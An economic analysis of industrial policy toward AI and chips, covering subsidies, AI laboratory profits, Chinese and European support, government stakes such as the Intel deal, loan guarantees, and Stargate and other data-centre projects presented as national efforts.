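How much of this benefit stays in the country depends on how far ideas spread. *Tariffs and Technological Hegemony* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2025) models a world in which ideas spread mainly within a country, while researchers and venture capital can move. A country that attracts them pays only what they are worth to the firms that employ them, and gets the wider benefits as well. The paper concludes that subsidies for private research, or public research programmes, suit this purpose better than tariffs. It adds that restricting the inflow of researchers can severely harm a country that already leads, and cites American visa fees for skilled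 workers as an example.

This argument gives no special reason to favour a domestically owned company, since Google DeepMind trains British engineers too. Goldfarb and Trefler likewise prefer research support that is open to all firms, partly because in many growth models the industry leader has the least reason to innovate. The leader's new products mostly replace its own sales instead of taking customers from a rival, as a challenger's would.

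### Airbus and memory chips

Airbus is the usual example of a national champion that succeeded. European governments began supporting it around 1970, when American companies dominated the market for large airliners and the market could probably support only two producers. Goldfarb and Trefler credit the subsidies with eventually forcing McDonnell Douglas out, and think they may have been worthwhile for European taxpayers despite their enormous size. Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing every year from 2019 to 2025, though Boeing's safety failures were a large part of the reason.

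The support also lasted much longer than a start-up phase. Goldfarb and Trefler note that it had continued for over four decades. They also note that in 2016 the World Trade Organization found that $10 billion of European subsidies broke its rules, as did comparable amounts for Boeing. The United States put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019, and the EU put tariffs on $4 billion of American goods the next year. Both sides suspended the tariffs in 2021. European taxpayers' profit or loss is hard to work out because nobody knows what the market would have looked like without Airbus.

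Japan protected its home market for memory chips while its firms expanded. In a 1988 study, Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman simulated the competition over one generation of these chips. They found that protection had probably been decisive in making Japanese firms successful exporters, but that Japan as a whole lost, because protection cost its chip buyers more than its producers gained. The policy therefore failed by the standard Brander and Spencer would apply.

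Memory chips are also the best-studied case of learning across borders. In 1994 Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that a chipmaker's costs fell by about 20% each time its cumulative output doubled. Firms learned about three times as much from a unit of their own output as from a unit of another firm's, but they learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones. A subsidy that sped up learning at a Japanese company would therefore have helped its American rivals as much as its Japanese ones. By the early 1990s South Korea's Samsung was the largest producer of memory chips.

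Like airliner makers, AI laboratories are few and have enormous fixed costs, but their knowledge seems to spread more the way it did among chipmakers. A frontier model loses its lead in weeks, while an airliner's design can earn money for decades.

### Whether AI laboratories earn excess profits

Excess profits are profits above what investors need to stay in a business, and without them a subsidy has nothing to shift. Anthropic's accounts show how uncertain such profits still are. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Revenue grew by 47%, much more slowly than in the previous quarter, as Nolan (2026) also stresses in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company has promised to spend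 about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Current losses don't settle the question, because the company may be investing to earn high profits later. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, doubt those profits will come. A business can switch its model supplier with a small change to its software, and cheap open-weight models limit what laboratories can charge. They compare $25 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with $1.15 for MiniMax's M2.5. Laboratories also have to spend what they earn on the next model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite the British firm EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its revenue on staying ahead, and needed a rescue by 1980.

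Grimm's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* takes the opposite view, arguing that a small advantage in ability can produce an enormous advantage in results. If leading laboratories use their own models and revenue to pull away, the leader may earn excess profits but "the second mover earns nothing". The reported revenue of Mistral, France's leading laboratory, was less than 1% of Anthropic's.

Neither view gives much support to subsidising a company that trails the frontier, because it would be competing for small profits on the first view and would be too far behind to earn any on the second. Subsidising a leader might pay off on the second view, but private investors already supply plenty of money. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) found that only two non-bank companies had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. A subsidy might therefore pay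 for work the company was going to do anyway.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo support public funding for a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, as a form of insurance. The model would keep prices down and give smaller powers an alternative if a foreign supplier cut them off. A government could reasonably pay for that even if the model never made a profit, just as it pays for emergency oil stocks. Chinese open-weight models already provide some of this protection, so the extra value of a shared model depends on how much European users trust the Chinese ones and expect them to stay available.

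### Who ends up with the money

Much of what AI laboratories learn crosses borders quickly, as the few months' lag between leading American and Chinese models suggests. One route is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some practical skill, however, stays near the people who have it. Goldfarb and Trefler point to the concentration of AI researchers in a few cities and to DeepMind, which opened an office in Edmonton because Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, lived there. Subsidising graduate training or a research centre is therefore more likely to benefit the host country than subsidising a model that anyone can download.

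Suppliers may receive part of the money too. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. Such a credit adds computing capacity if manufacturers can quickly make more chips. Otherwise, buyers bid up the price of the same chips, and much of the credit goes to chipmakers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a forecast that AI chips will take up 60% of TSMC's most sought-after production capacity in 2026 and 90% in 2027, so the second outcome is a real danger for the next few years. The United States would recover some of that money through Nvidia's profits, but a European country would recover much less.

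AI companies' customers seem likely to gain more than their owners, because competition keeps prices low and a useful model can raise productivity in many industries. This is a reason to help businesses adopt AI, whoever supplies it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a theoretical study, shows that a small usage subsidy can benefit everyone in some markets, but that in others the leading developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy and makes its model less open, so customers pay more. A government that subsidises adoption should therefore watch prices and let companies spend the money with any supplier.

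### Chinese and European support

According to *Subsidising the Chokepoint* (Martín Espejo, 2026), China, the EU and the United States now aim most of their industrial subsidies at the same narrow group of advanced technologies. China built its system over more than a decade, while the EU shifted this way after 2017 and the United States after 2020. This looks more like the "both subsidise" column of the worked example than a chance for one country to gain alone.

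| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | City vouchers that pay part of a firm's bill | Free time on public supercomputers for start-ups and small firms |
| Research tax relief | Firms deduct twice their eligible research spending | Varies by country; France gives a credit of 30% up to a limit |
| Electricity | Some provinces cut bills for data centres using Chinese chips | Generally high power prices |
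| Main recipients | Many competing firms | Start-ups, research groups and joint projects |

The Chinese compute vouchers are modest by the industry's standards. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers in July 2025, enough to help start-ups but not to fund a frontier laboratory. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that compute subsidies can benefit consumers, model providers and the companies that build on their models at the same time, but only under certain conditions. The electricity discounts more clearly favour national champions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that they cut some data centres' bills by up to half and excluded data centres using foreign chips. The discounts partly offset the cost of Chinese chips' higher power use, so much of the benefit goes to Huawei and other chipmakers.

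Subsidising Chinese laboratories looks like a weak way to earn excess profits for China, because many of them compete fiercely on price and foreigners can download their best models for free. But Beijing may have other aims. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a strategy of cheap models suited to particular industries, which could raise productivity sooner and win users in developing countries. A government may also value a rival's losses. In the worked example, the home country gains 50 and the foreign country loses 175, so a subsidy too large to pay for itself could still appeal to a state that cares about its relative position.

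Europe's difficulty is scale. Martens (2024) argued that the EU's supercomputers were poorly suited to AI models, that catching up with the largest American companies already cost more than EU budgets could cover, and that European firms lacked large commercial markets for their models. The EU has since opened more AI-focused computing centres, but private spending has also grown. Grimm puts Meta's spending on chips this year at $125 billion, more than Germany's defence budget, and Meta still hasn't caught up with the leaders.

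Earlier joint projects also give reason for caution. France and Germany launched Quaero in 2005 as an answer to Google, but they disagreed and split off a German project called Theseus. Both projects had ended by 2013. France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch a different kind of project, the European Frontier AI Initiative, in early 2026. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* calls it the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative. A non-profit has no shareholders to collect excess profits, so its value to Europe has to come from the researchers it trains, the models it shares and the protection it offers if foreign suppliers become unreliable.

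## Judging public stakes, loan guarantees and backstops

A government can support a company without an outright subsidy by buying its shares, guaranteeing its debts or promising to buy its products. These instruments differ in who gains if the company succeeds, who pays if it fails, and who makes its decisions.

| Instrument | Who gains if the company does well | What the public can lose | What the government controls |
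|---|---|---|---|
| Common shares | The public, in proportion to its stake | The price it paid | Votes, unless it signs them away |
| Warrant: a right to buy shares later at a fixed price | The public, if the share price rises above that price | Whatever it gave for the warrant | Nothing until it buys the shares |
| Golden share: a special share with a veto | The other shareholders | Usually nothing | The decisions on an agreed list |
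| Loan guarantee | Shareholders and lenders; the public gets at most a fee | The debt the company doesn't repay | The conditions of the loan |
| Purchase commitment | Shareholders; the public gets the goods | The cost of goods it doesn't need or overpays for | The terms of the contract |
| Unstated expectation of rescue | Shareholders and lenders | The cost of a rescue | Nothing beforehand |

### The price of a guarantee

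Suppose the government guarantees $100 billion that an AI company borrows for data centres. If the chance of default is 10%, and the lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the expected cost to the public is

$100 billion × 0.10 × 0.60 = $6 billion

The $6 billion is an average of two outcomes, a 90% chance that the government pays nothing and a 10% chance that it pays $60 billion. Such outcomes average out across thousands of small, unrelated loans, but not if the money goes to one company, or to several AI companies that would all fail in the same downturn. The borrower gains even if it never defaults. If the guarantee cut its interest rate by two percentage points, it would save $2 billion a year.

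Before 1992, the US budget recorded only the cash a guarantee paid out or brought in each year, so a new guarantee looked free. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the budget instead records the expected lifetime cost when the government provides the credit, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Reform* explains. Officials convert future payments into today's money and subtract any fees. If the $6 billion fell due in five years and the Treasury's borrowing rate were 4%, the recorded cost would be about $4.9 billion. An upfront fee of 2% would reduce it to $2.9 billion.

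The Government Accountability Office reports that some experts think this method understates the cost because it leaves out some market risk. Companies tend to default in recessions, when the government can least afford to pay, and a private guarantor would charge extra for that risk. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) therefore also estimates a "fair value", which includes it. Under the standard method, it expected the loans and guarantees issued in 2026 to save the government money.

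Budget rules treat share purchases much more harshly than loan guarantees. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, explains that the budget counts the full price of shares as spending and has little way to show later gains. An agency with $6 billion could therefore buy $6 billion of shares or guarantee roughly $100 billion of debt. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that such rules push agencies into worse decisions.

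An unstated expectation of rescue doesn't appear in the budget. The mortgage company Freddie Mac had no federal guarantee on its debts, but investors assumed the U.S. government would support it, and in September 2008 the government committed up to $100 billion to keep it solvent.

### Intel

Intel says it is the only company that both develops and makes leading-edge processor chips in the United States. In August 2025 it agreed to sell the US government 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. Intel was already due all of this money: $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

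The government got no board seat and no right to inside information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It received a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its foundry (its chip-manufacturing business) falls below 51%.

| Date | Share price | Value of 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, agreed price | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
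| 22 June 2026, record close | $140.94 | $61 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24 billion |
| 1 December 2026 | $62.54 | $27 billion |

The June and November prices come from Phillips (2026), *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, and the December price from the Los Angeles Times (2026), *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give*. The totals overstate what the government holds. Intel initially issued only about 275 million shares and is holding the rest until it receives its Secure Enclave payments, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. Intel had issued about 24 million more in the nine months to late September. The government therefore had roughly 300 million shares, worth about $19 billion at the December price.

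Taxpayers are better off than if Intel had received the same money as a grant, and Intel's other shareholders now own less of the company. But the share price is poor evidence that the stake made the country safer. Phillips notes that the chip companies Arm and Marvell also reached record prices in June and have since fallen 60% and 55%, so much of the swing in Intel's price probably reflects investors' changing hopes for AI.

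The shares also replaced terms that served the security purpose more directly. The grant paid Intel only if it reached construction and production targets. The new deal dropped those targets for the $5.7 billion and ended the government's right to reclaim part of an earlier $2.2 billion grant. The warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories, since exercising it at the December price would have earned the government about $10 billion at other shareholders' expense. But Intel's 2024 grant contract already required it to keep at least 50.1% of the foundry if it turned the business into a separate private company.

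CEPA, another think tank, argues that public stakes deter foreign takeovers, steady a company's finances and attract private investors. But the government can already block foreign takeovers on security grounds, and the grants would have supplied the same cash. The claim about private investors is harder to dismiss, because Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel a few weeks after the government did, though Nvidia also had business reasons for investing.

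Intel may not have felt free to refuse. Primack (2026) reports in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that, according to board papers unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel and the department both say the deal was legal.

### The wider portfolio

By October 2026 the Trump administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants, worth around $30 billion, according to Mint. They included 14 in chips, at least 16 in metals and minerals, and 9 in quantum computing. Hillman's *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a later count, lists 48 deals worth $30.3 billion. The totals include preliminary agreements, and most of the quantum deals had not yet closed in October.

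The Pentagon's deal with the rare-earth company MP Materials shows how a purchase commitment can protect a company in a way that shares cannot. In July 2025 the Pentagon invested $400 million for an effective stake of about 15%, SAN reports. It also promised the company a minimum price for its main product for ten years. The minimum price directly protects against the risk that Chinese producers would cut prices until the American mine failed. The shares mainly let taxpayers recover some of the money if the company prospers.

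When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the U.S. government took a golden share, which gives it no claim on profits but lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. A binding agreement with the buyer could have contained the same promises, though a veto is quicker to use than a lawsuit.

The government does not publish a complete list of these holdings. Roytburg found them spread across at least four agencies. Of these, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to own shares. The 2008 bank rescue programme had its own inspector general and a congressional oversight panel. The government also planned to sell the stakes it took during that crisis, whereas the Intel and MP Materials deals have no exit plan.

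### OpenAI and the word "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps governments would help finance its data centres. She mentioned a federal "backstop", or guarantee, which would lower OpenAI's borrowing costs and let it borrow more against its chips. Within hours she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had muddied her point.

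Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, but he said it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, as Reuters later noted. Earlier that year, OpenAI had asked the US government to support data centres with loans and guaranteed public demand, which would also pass some of the risk to taxpayers.

The security argument for guaranteeing a chip factory's loans is stronger than the one for guaranteeing loans for OpenAI's data centres. Several companies and the military could buy from the factory, and the United States has few factories that make advanced chips. A guarantee for one laboratory's data centres would back its position in the commercial race with public money. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and pointed out that the country had at least five major frontier companies,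 so if one failed, others would take its place. If the military needs more compute, it can sign a contract to rent some, whereas a guarantee would not necessarily give it any.

### From 5% to half

In June 2026 Reuters relayed a report that officials had discussed having AI companies give the government some of their shares. Altman had suggested the idea to Trump in 2025. By July, OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake, worth nearly $43 billion at its valuation of $852 billion, or $62.5 billion at November's valuation of $1.25 trillion. Altman wanted Google, Meta and Anthropic to also contribute 5% each to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. SAN said the talks were at an early stage and the fund would probably need an act of Congress.

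Altman presented the plan as a way to share AI's gains and did not claim that national security required it. A tax could achieve much of the same goal. The federal government already takes 21% of a company's taxable profits, which resembles owning a large stake without votes. One advantage of shares is that they can gain value while a company is still losing money. But the payments per person would be small. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, OpenAI's $43 billion would give each American about $6 a year.

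Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June, would give the public a much larger stake by taking half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, estimates that a 5% dividend would pay every American more than $1,000 a year. A 5% contribution from the same companies would pay about $100. The office adds that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell, but the public's half would also lose value, which would reduce the dividend.

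The bill would also give the government real control through a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, which would vote the shares and could block harmful decisions. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but a safety law could do that without ownership and could also cover companies too small for the fund. *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, provides the best argument for giving the government votes. It showed that ownership matters most when contracts can't specify in advance what a company should do, and AI changes fast enough to make this a serious problem. The argument doesn't support stakes like the one in Intel, where the government promised to vote with the board.

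Critics quoted by The Center Square say the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. A tax on existing shares can't undo past investment, but investors might put less into new companies if they feared a second "one-time" tax.

### Chinese state shareholders

The Chinese government holds many of its chip investments through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. Its third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than the whole American portfolio. The fund has invested in SMIC, the main manufacturer of Huawei's AI chips, and in the memory-chip maker YMTC. In January 2025 it helped set up a separate AI fund of about 60 billion yuan. City governments invest too, and funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu in March 2025.

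The security argument for state ownership is stronger in China's chip industry, because export controls make factories riskier for private investors and money raised by selling shares has no fixed repayment date. Long-term orders could provide some of the same support, but they wouldn't pay for a factory before it had chips to sell. The results have been mixed. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group controlled by a state university, defaulted on a bond in 2020, although many investors had assumed the state would rescue it. In 2022, Chinese authorities opened a corruption investigation into the Big Fund's head.

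Beijing also uses tiny stakes to control companies. In 2021 state investors bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. The government can often exert control without a stake, as when it used its foreign-investment rules to make Meta give up Manus.

### When the regulator is also an owner

Trump has suggested that the government may take more stakes. When TIME asked him about OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of that company too. According to Primack, senior officials say people should take the idea seriously.

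A US government stake in Nvidia would probably add little to national security, because the government already decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China and collects a 25% charge on those sales. If the government owned 10% of Nvidia and a new export control cut the company's value by $100 billion, the government would lose $10 billion on paper. Officials might still impose the control, but they would have a new reason to hesitate.

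This conflict partly exists already, because corporate tax gives the government an interest in profits. But the tax applies to every company, while a stake in Intel gives the government a reason to prefer Intel to its competitors. Officials might act on that preference by helping Intel win customers. The Intel board papers record advice that the board should consider what the administration could do to help the company, "including with customers". If officials steer orders to Intel, its shares may rise while a better American supplier loses business.

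Supporters reply that the public should share in gains it has paid for. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the Intel deal by saying America should get "the benefit of the bargain", according to Fortune (2025). The argument is strongest when a company needs public money and can't raise funds on similar terms elsewhere. A loan with warrants can give taxpayers some of the gains without giving the government shareholder votes, as in the Pentagon's $620 million loan to the magnet maker Vulcan Elements. The argument is weaker for a frontier laboratory that private investors are eager to fund.

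The government's conflict of interest also depends on how it holds the shares. According to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026), OpenAI has proposed a public fund that would invest in companies that use AI as well as those that build it. The fund would gain from both cheap AI and the laboratories' profits, so it would lose less if a regulator delayed one company's model.

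## Judging infrastructure ventures presented as national projects

A government can promote a data centre as a national project without owning any of it. President Trump announced Stargate, the best-known example, at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle joined him.

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as a new company that intends to invest $500 billion over four years, starting immediately with $100 billion. Its first shareholders would be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and Abu Dhabi's MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for finance and OpenAI for operations, while Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners. The companies promised to secure American leadership in AI and help protect national security, and also wrote that they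 were building the infrastructure "for OpenAI".

### From announced money to working computers

Figures for Stargate measure different things. The Information's early report, *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture*, gives what two shareholders would invest. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) counts the capacity the company had secured. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate what exists at the first site, in Texas. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* has the latest news on the other Oracle sites.

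| Measure | Latest figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money announced | $500 billion over four years | 21 January 2025 | OpenAI |
| Shareholders' money committed | $19 billion each from OpenAI and SoftBank | January 2025 | The Information |
| Capacity secured | More than 10 gigawatts (GW) | 29 April 2026 | OpenAI |
| Cost of what exists | $31.2 billion at Abilene (estimate) | 1 November 2026 | Epoch AI |
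| Sites confirmed in operation | Abilene; the next was awaiting its chips | 20 November 2026 | CNA |
| Power in operation | 618 megawatts (MW) confirmed | 10 September 2026 | Oracle, cited by Epoch AI |
| Power in operation | 824 MW (estimate) | 1 November 2026 | Epoch AI |

The $31.2 billion is about 6% of the announced sum, 21 months into a four-year plan. Total spending must be higher, because the estimate leaves out unfinished sites. In *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Epoch AI found construction or site work at all seven American locations in April and thought there was enough time to finish by 2029. Work has followed the announcement, but anyone who counted the $500 billion as investment in 2025 was counting planned spending.

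OpenAI has also changed what it measures. The January 2025 announcement gave no capacity target, but that July OpenAI described the pledge as $500 billion for 10 GW. By the following April it was celebrating having "secured" 10 GW, which meant it had signed contracts for that capacity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that the total included 2 GW from Amazon, which was not a founding partner. Bloomberg calls Stargate a catchall brand for OpenAI's data-centre plans. A reader who adds up the announcements will therefore count the same capacity several times.

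Even the gigawatt figures may not be comparable. The 824 MW at Abilene is IT power, the electricity the computers themselves use. Epoch AI puts the finished site at about 1.2 GW when cooling and lighting are included.

### Five questions about a "national" project

A reader can judge whether a project is national by asking who owns the assets, who pays, who may use the capacity, what the state contributed, and what it can demand in an emergency. Two public programmes are useful comparisons. The Genesis Mission is the US Energy Department's programme to link its supercomputers, data and AI models for scientific research. China's "East Data, West Computing" programme steers data centres towards western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper.

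| | Stargate, Abilene | Stargate UAE | Genesis Mission | East Data, West Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Private investors (buildings), Oracle (chips) | G42, an AI company with Abu Dhabi's backing, is building it | Mainly the Energy Department | State telecom companies and private firms |
| Who pays | Oracle, its investors and lenders, and OpenAI through its rent | G42 and its partners | Mostly US taxpayers | Companies and government |
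| Users | OpenAI | OpenAI and others | National laboratories and their partners | Public and commercial customers |
| State's contribution | Permits | Backing for G42, power; US export licences | Money, land, staff, data | Planning, networks, some money |
| Emergency powers | Priority orders, so far untested on AI | UAE controls the site, US the chip supply | Direct use | Requisition |

A joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure owns the buildings at Abilene, and SoftBank did not help pay for them, according to Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of OpenAI. Oracle owns the chips. Stargate, the company announced at the White House, seems to have built nothing. *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, published by The Decoder, cites reporting by The Information that the company had hired no staff and was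 developing no data centres more than a year after the announcement. The partners had argued about who was responsible for what, and OpenAI eventually made separate deals with Oracle and SoftBank.

In November 2026 Oracle raised $20 billion, half in shares and half in debt, and declared its OpenAI contract fully funded. It was counting vendor financing, which is money from its own suppliers and is easy to count twice. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a laboratory, the laboratory pays $10 billion to rent computers from a cloud company, and the cloud company spends $10 billion on Nvidia chips. The three announcements total $30 billion, but the country has gained $10 billion worth of chips, and no money has come from outside the three firms. The safest method is to count each item the owners spend money on, such as land, buildings, power and chips, only once, when the equipment is in place.

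OpenAI's campus in Ohio shows how complicated these ventures can be. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy, the SoftBank company that will own the site and supply it with at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nvidia is buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy and backstopping the first 4.25 GW. Nvidia would reportedly pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI leaves, no other tenant appears and SB Energy has to sell at a loss. The site is expected to house hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, so Nvidia is supporting its own sales. The $105 billion is a potential payment and shouldn't be counted in any investment total. OpenAI's finance chief had once suggested a government backstop, but here Nvidia's shareholders carry the risk instead of taxpayers.

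The clearest sign that a project is commercial is who uses the capacity. Data Center Dynamics reported at the start that OpenAI would have exclusive use of the data centres, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at Abilene. Epoch AI ranks Abilene third by IT power among known AI data centres, behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 (1,246 MW) and the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic (1,037 MW). Adding the three together is reasonable when measuring how much compute is on American soil, but the total isn't the US government's capacity. Each site helps one company compete with the other two, and the army would have to buy access from a supplier that may refuse its terms, as Anthropic did.

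### What governments supply and what they can demand

At the launch, Trump offered emergency declarations to help Stargate's builders produce electricity and said "China is a competitor", according to Scientific American. But construction at Abilene had begun in 2024, under his predecessor. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe applied to Texas for a permit to build a 360 MW power plant there five months before the launch and received it in six days. Trump's White House therefore can't take credit for starting the Abilene site, though it may have helped with later ones.

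Texas has had at least as much power over the project as Washington. In November 2026 it approved 620 gas engines, with a capacity of 2,582 MW, for OpenAI's next campus in Shackelford County. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) also reports that the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on pausing all data-centre permits until the state has new safeguards. Such a pause could slow the project for local reasons, even though it is presented as a national one.

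A government has more control over a venture on public land, because it can attach conditions to the lease. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced a private AI campus at its old uranium enrichment site in Paducah, Kentucky. Kimani (2026), in *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub*, describes a 1.8 GW data centre that the investment firm Brookfield would build, with power from NextEra. The $100 billion would be private money, and the campus would create about 600 permanent jobs. A legislator could usefully ask what the department gets for its land, such as rent, a share of the computing time or priority access to it in a crisis.

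The US government's main emergency tool is the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Officials could try to use it to put a government order for computing time at Abilene ahead of OpenAI's, but no court has ruled on such an order. Computing time is of limited use without a model and people who know how to run it. Governments have so far been quicker to claim data centres' electricity. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department authorised the Texas grid operator to call on data centres' backup generators.

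### Stargate abroad

Accounts of Stargate in the United Arab Emirates differ even on its size. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) distinguishes the UAE-US AI Campus, a plan for up to 5 GW near Abu Dhabi, from Stargate UAE, its 1 GW first phase. But *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the country's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, described Stargate as a 5 GW project that would cost more than $30 billion. Abilene cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of total site power, chips included. At that price, $30 billion would pay for little more than 1 GW, so the minister's figure probably covers only the first phase or leaves out most of the chips.

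The campus comes closer to being a national project for the UAE than Abilene does for the United States. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. One of the contractors, ALEC, belongs to Dubai's state investment company, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. The US government's contribution is mostly diplomatic. The two governments unveiled the campus during a visit by Trump, and Washington licenses the chips. The UAE's ambassador announced that the first advanced chips had arrived by May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

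No one had confirmed any computing power at the site by late October. In August, an executive at Khazna, the data-centre company working on the campus, said two 100 MW buildings were enclosed and customers would get capacity before the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In October, The National could not establish how far the first phase had progressed.

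Location matters most in an emergency. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and the next month Iran's military named Stargate as a target in a video. The National, citing Reuters, reported that the UAE was reworking the 5 GW plan into smaller sites, some underground, with air defences. Smaller sites would each need their own grid connection and backup power, and training a large model works best when the chips are close together. In a war, the United States would depend on the UAE to protect the computers.

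OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, citing electricity prices and uncertain regulation. It also dropped a site in Norway. The British project would have started with 8,000 chips and might have grown to 31,000. Any official who had already counted those chips as national capacity was relying on the company to stay interested.

### Projects that are public by the same test

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It covers fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. The Energy Department already owns the main supercomputers, pays for them with money from Congress and decides who uses them. One, El Capitan in California, mainly supports work on nuclear weapons. The government doesn't need emergency powers to use these machines.

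However, they are small by commercial standards. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, the three fastest supercomputers on the Top500 list in November 2025, together drew about 93 MW in the tests behind that ranking, less than one of Abilene's eight buildings uses at full power. Some newer machines are only partly public, so each machine in Genesis needs to be checked separately. When the department and AMD announced two supercomputers for Oak Ridge in October 2025, an official told Reuters that companies would supply the equipment and capital, the department would host the machines, and both would share the computing time.

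By early 2022, China had approved eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters for its East Data, West Computing project. The state chooses the regions and plans the networks. Its telecom companies own many of the data centres, but private companies such as Tencent have built there too. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation allows the authorities to requisition civilian property in an emergency, with compensation for the owners.

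Chinese officials' figures need the same care as OpenAI's. In 2024 the head of the National Data Administration put direct investment in the hubs at more than 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) and said it had prompted over 200 billion yuan of investment in all. The second claim holds only if companies would otherwise have built less. Public planning also doesn't guarantee customers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that some Chinese data centres were running at only 20–30% of capacity and that Beijing was planning a network to sell the surplus.

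### The case for private capacity as a national asset

Defenders of projects like Stargate can argue that a privately owned project serves a national purpose. In a 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI pointed out that China had added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW. It called the difference an "electron gap" that endangered American leadership. On this view, the country needs far more power and compute than public budgets will pay for, and private companies are willing to build it.

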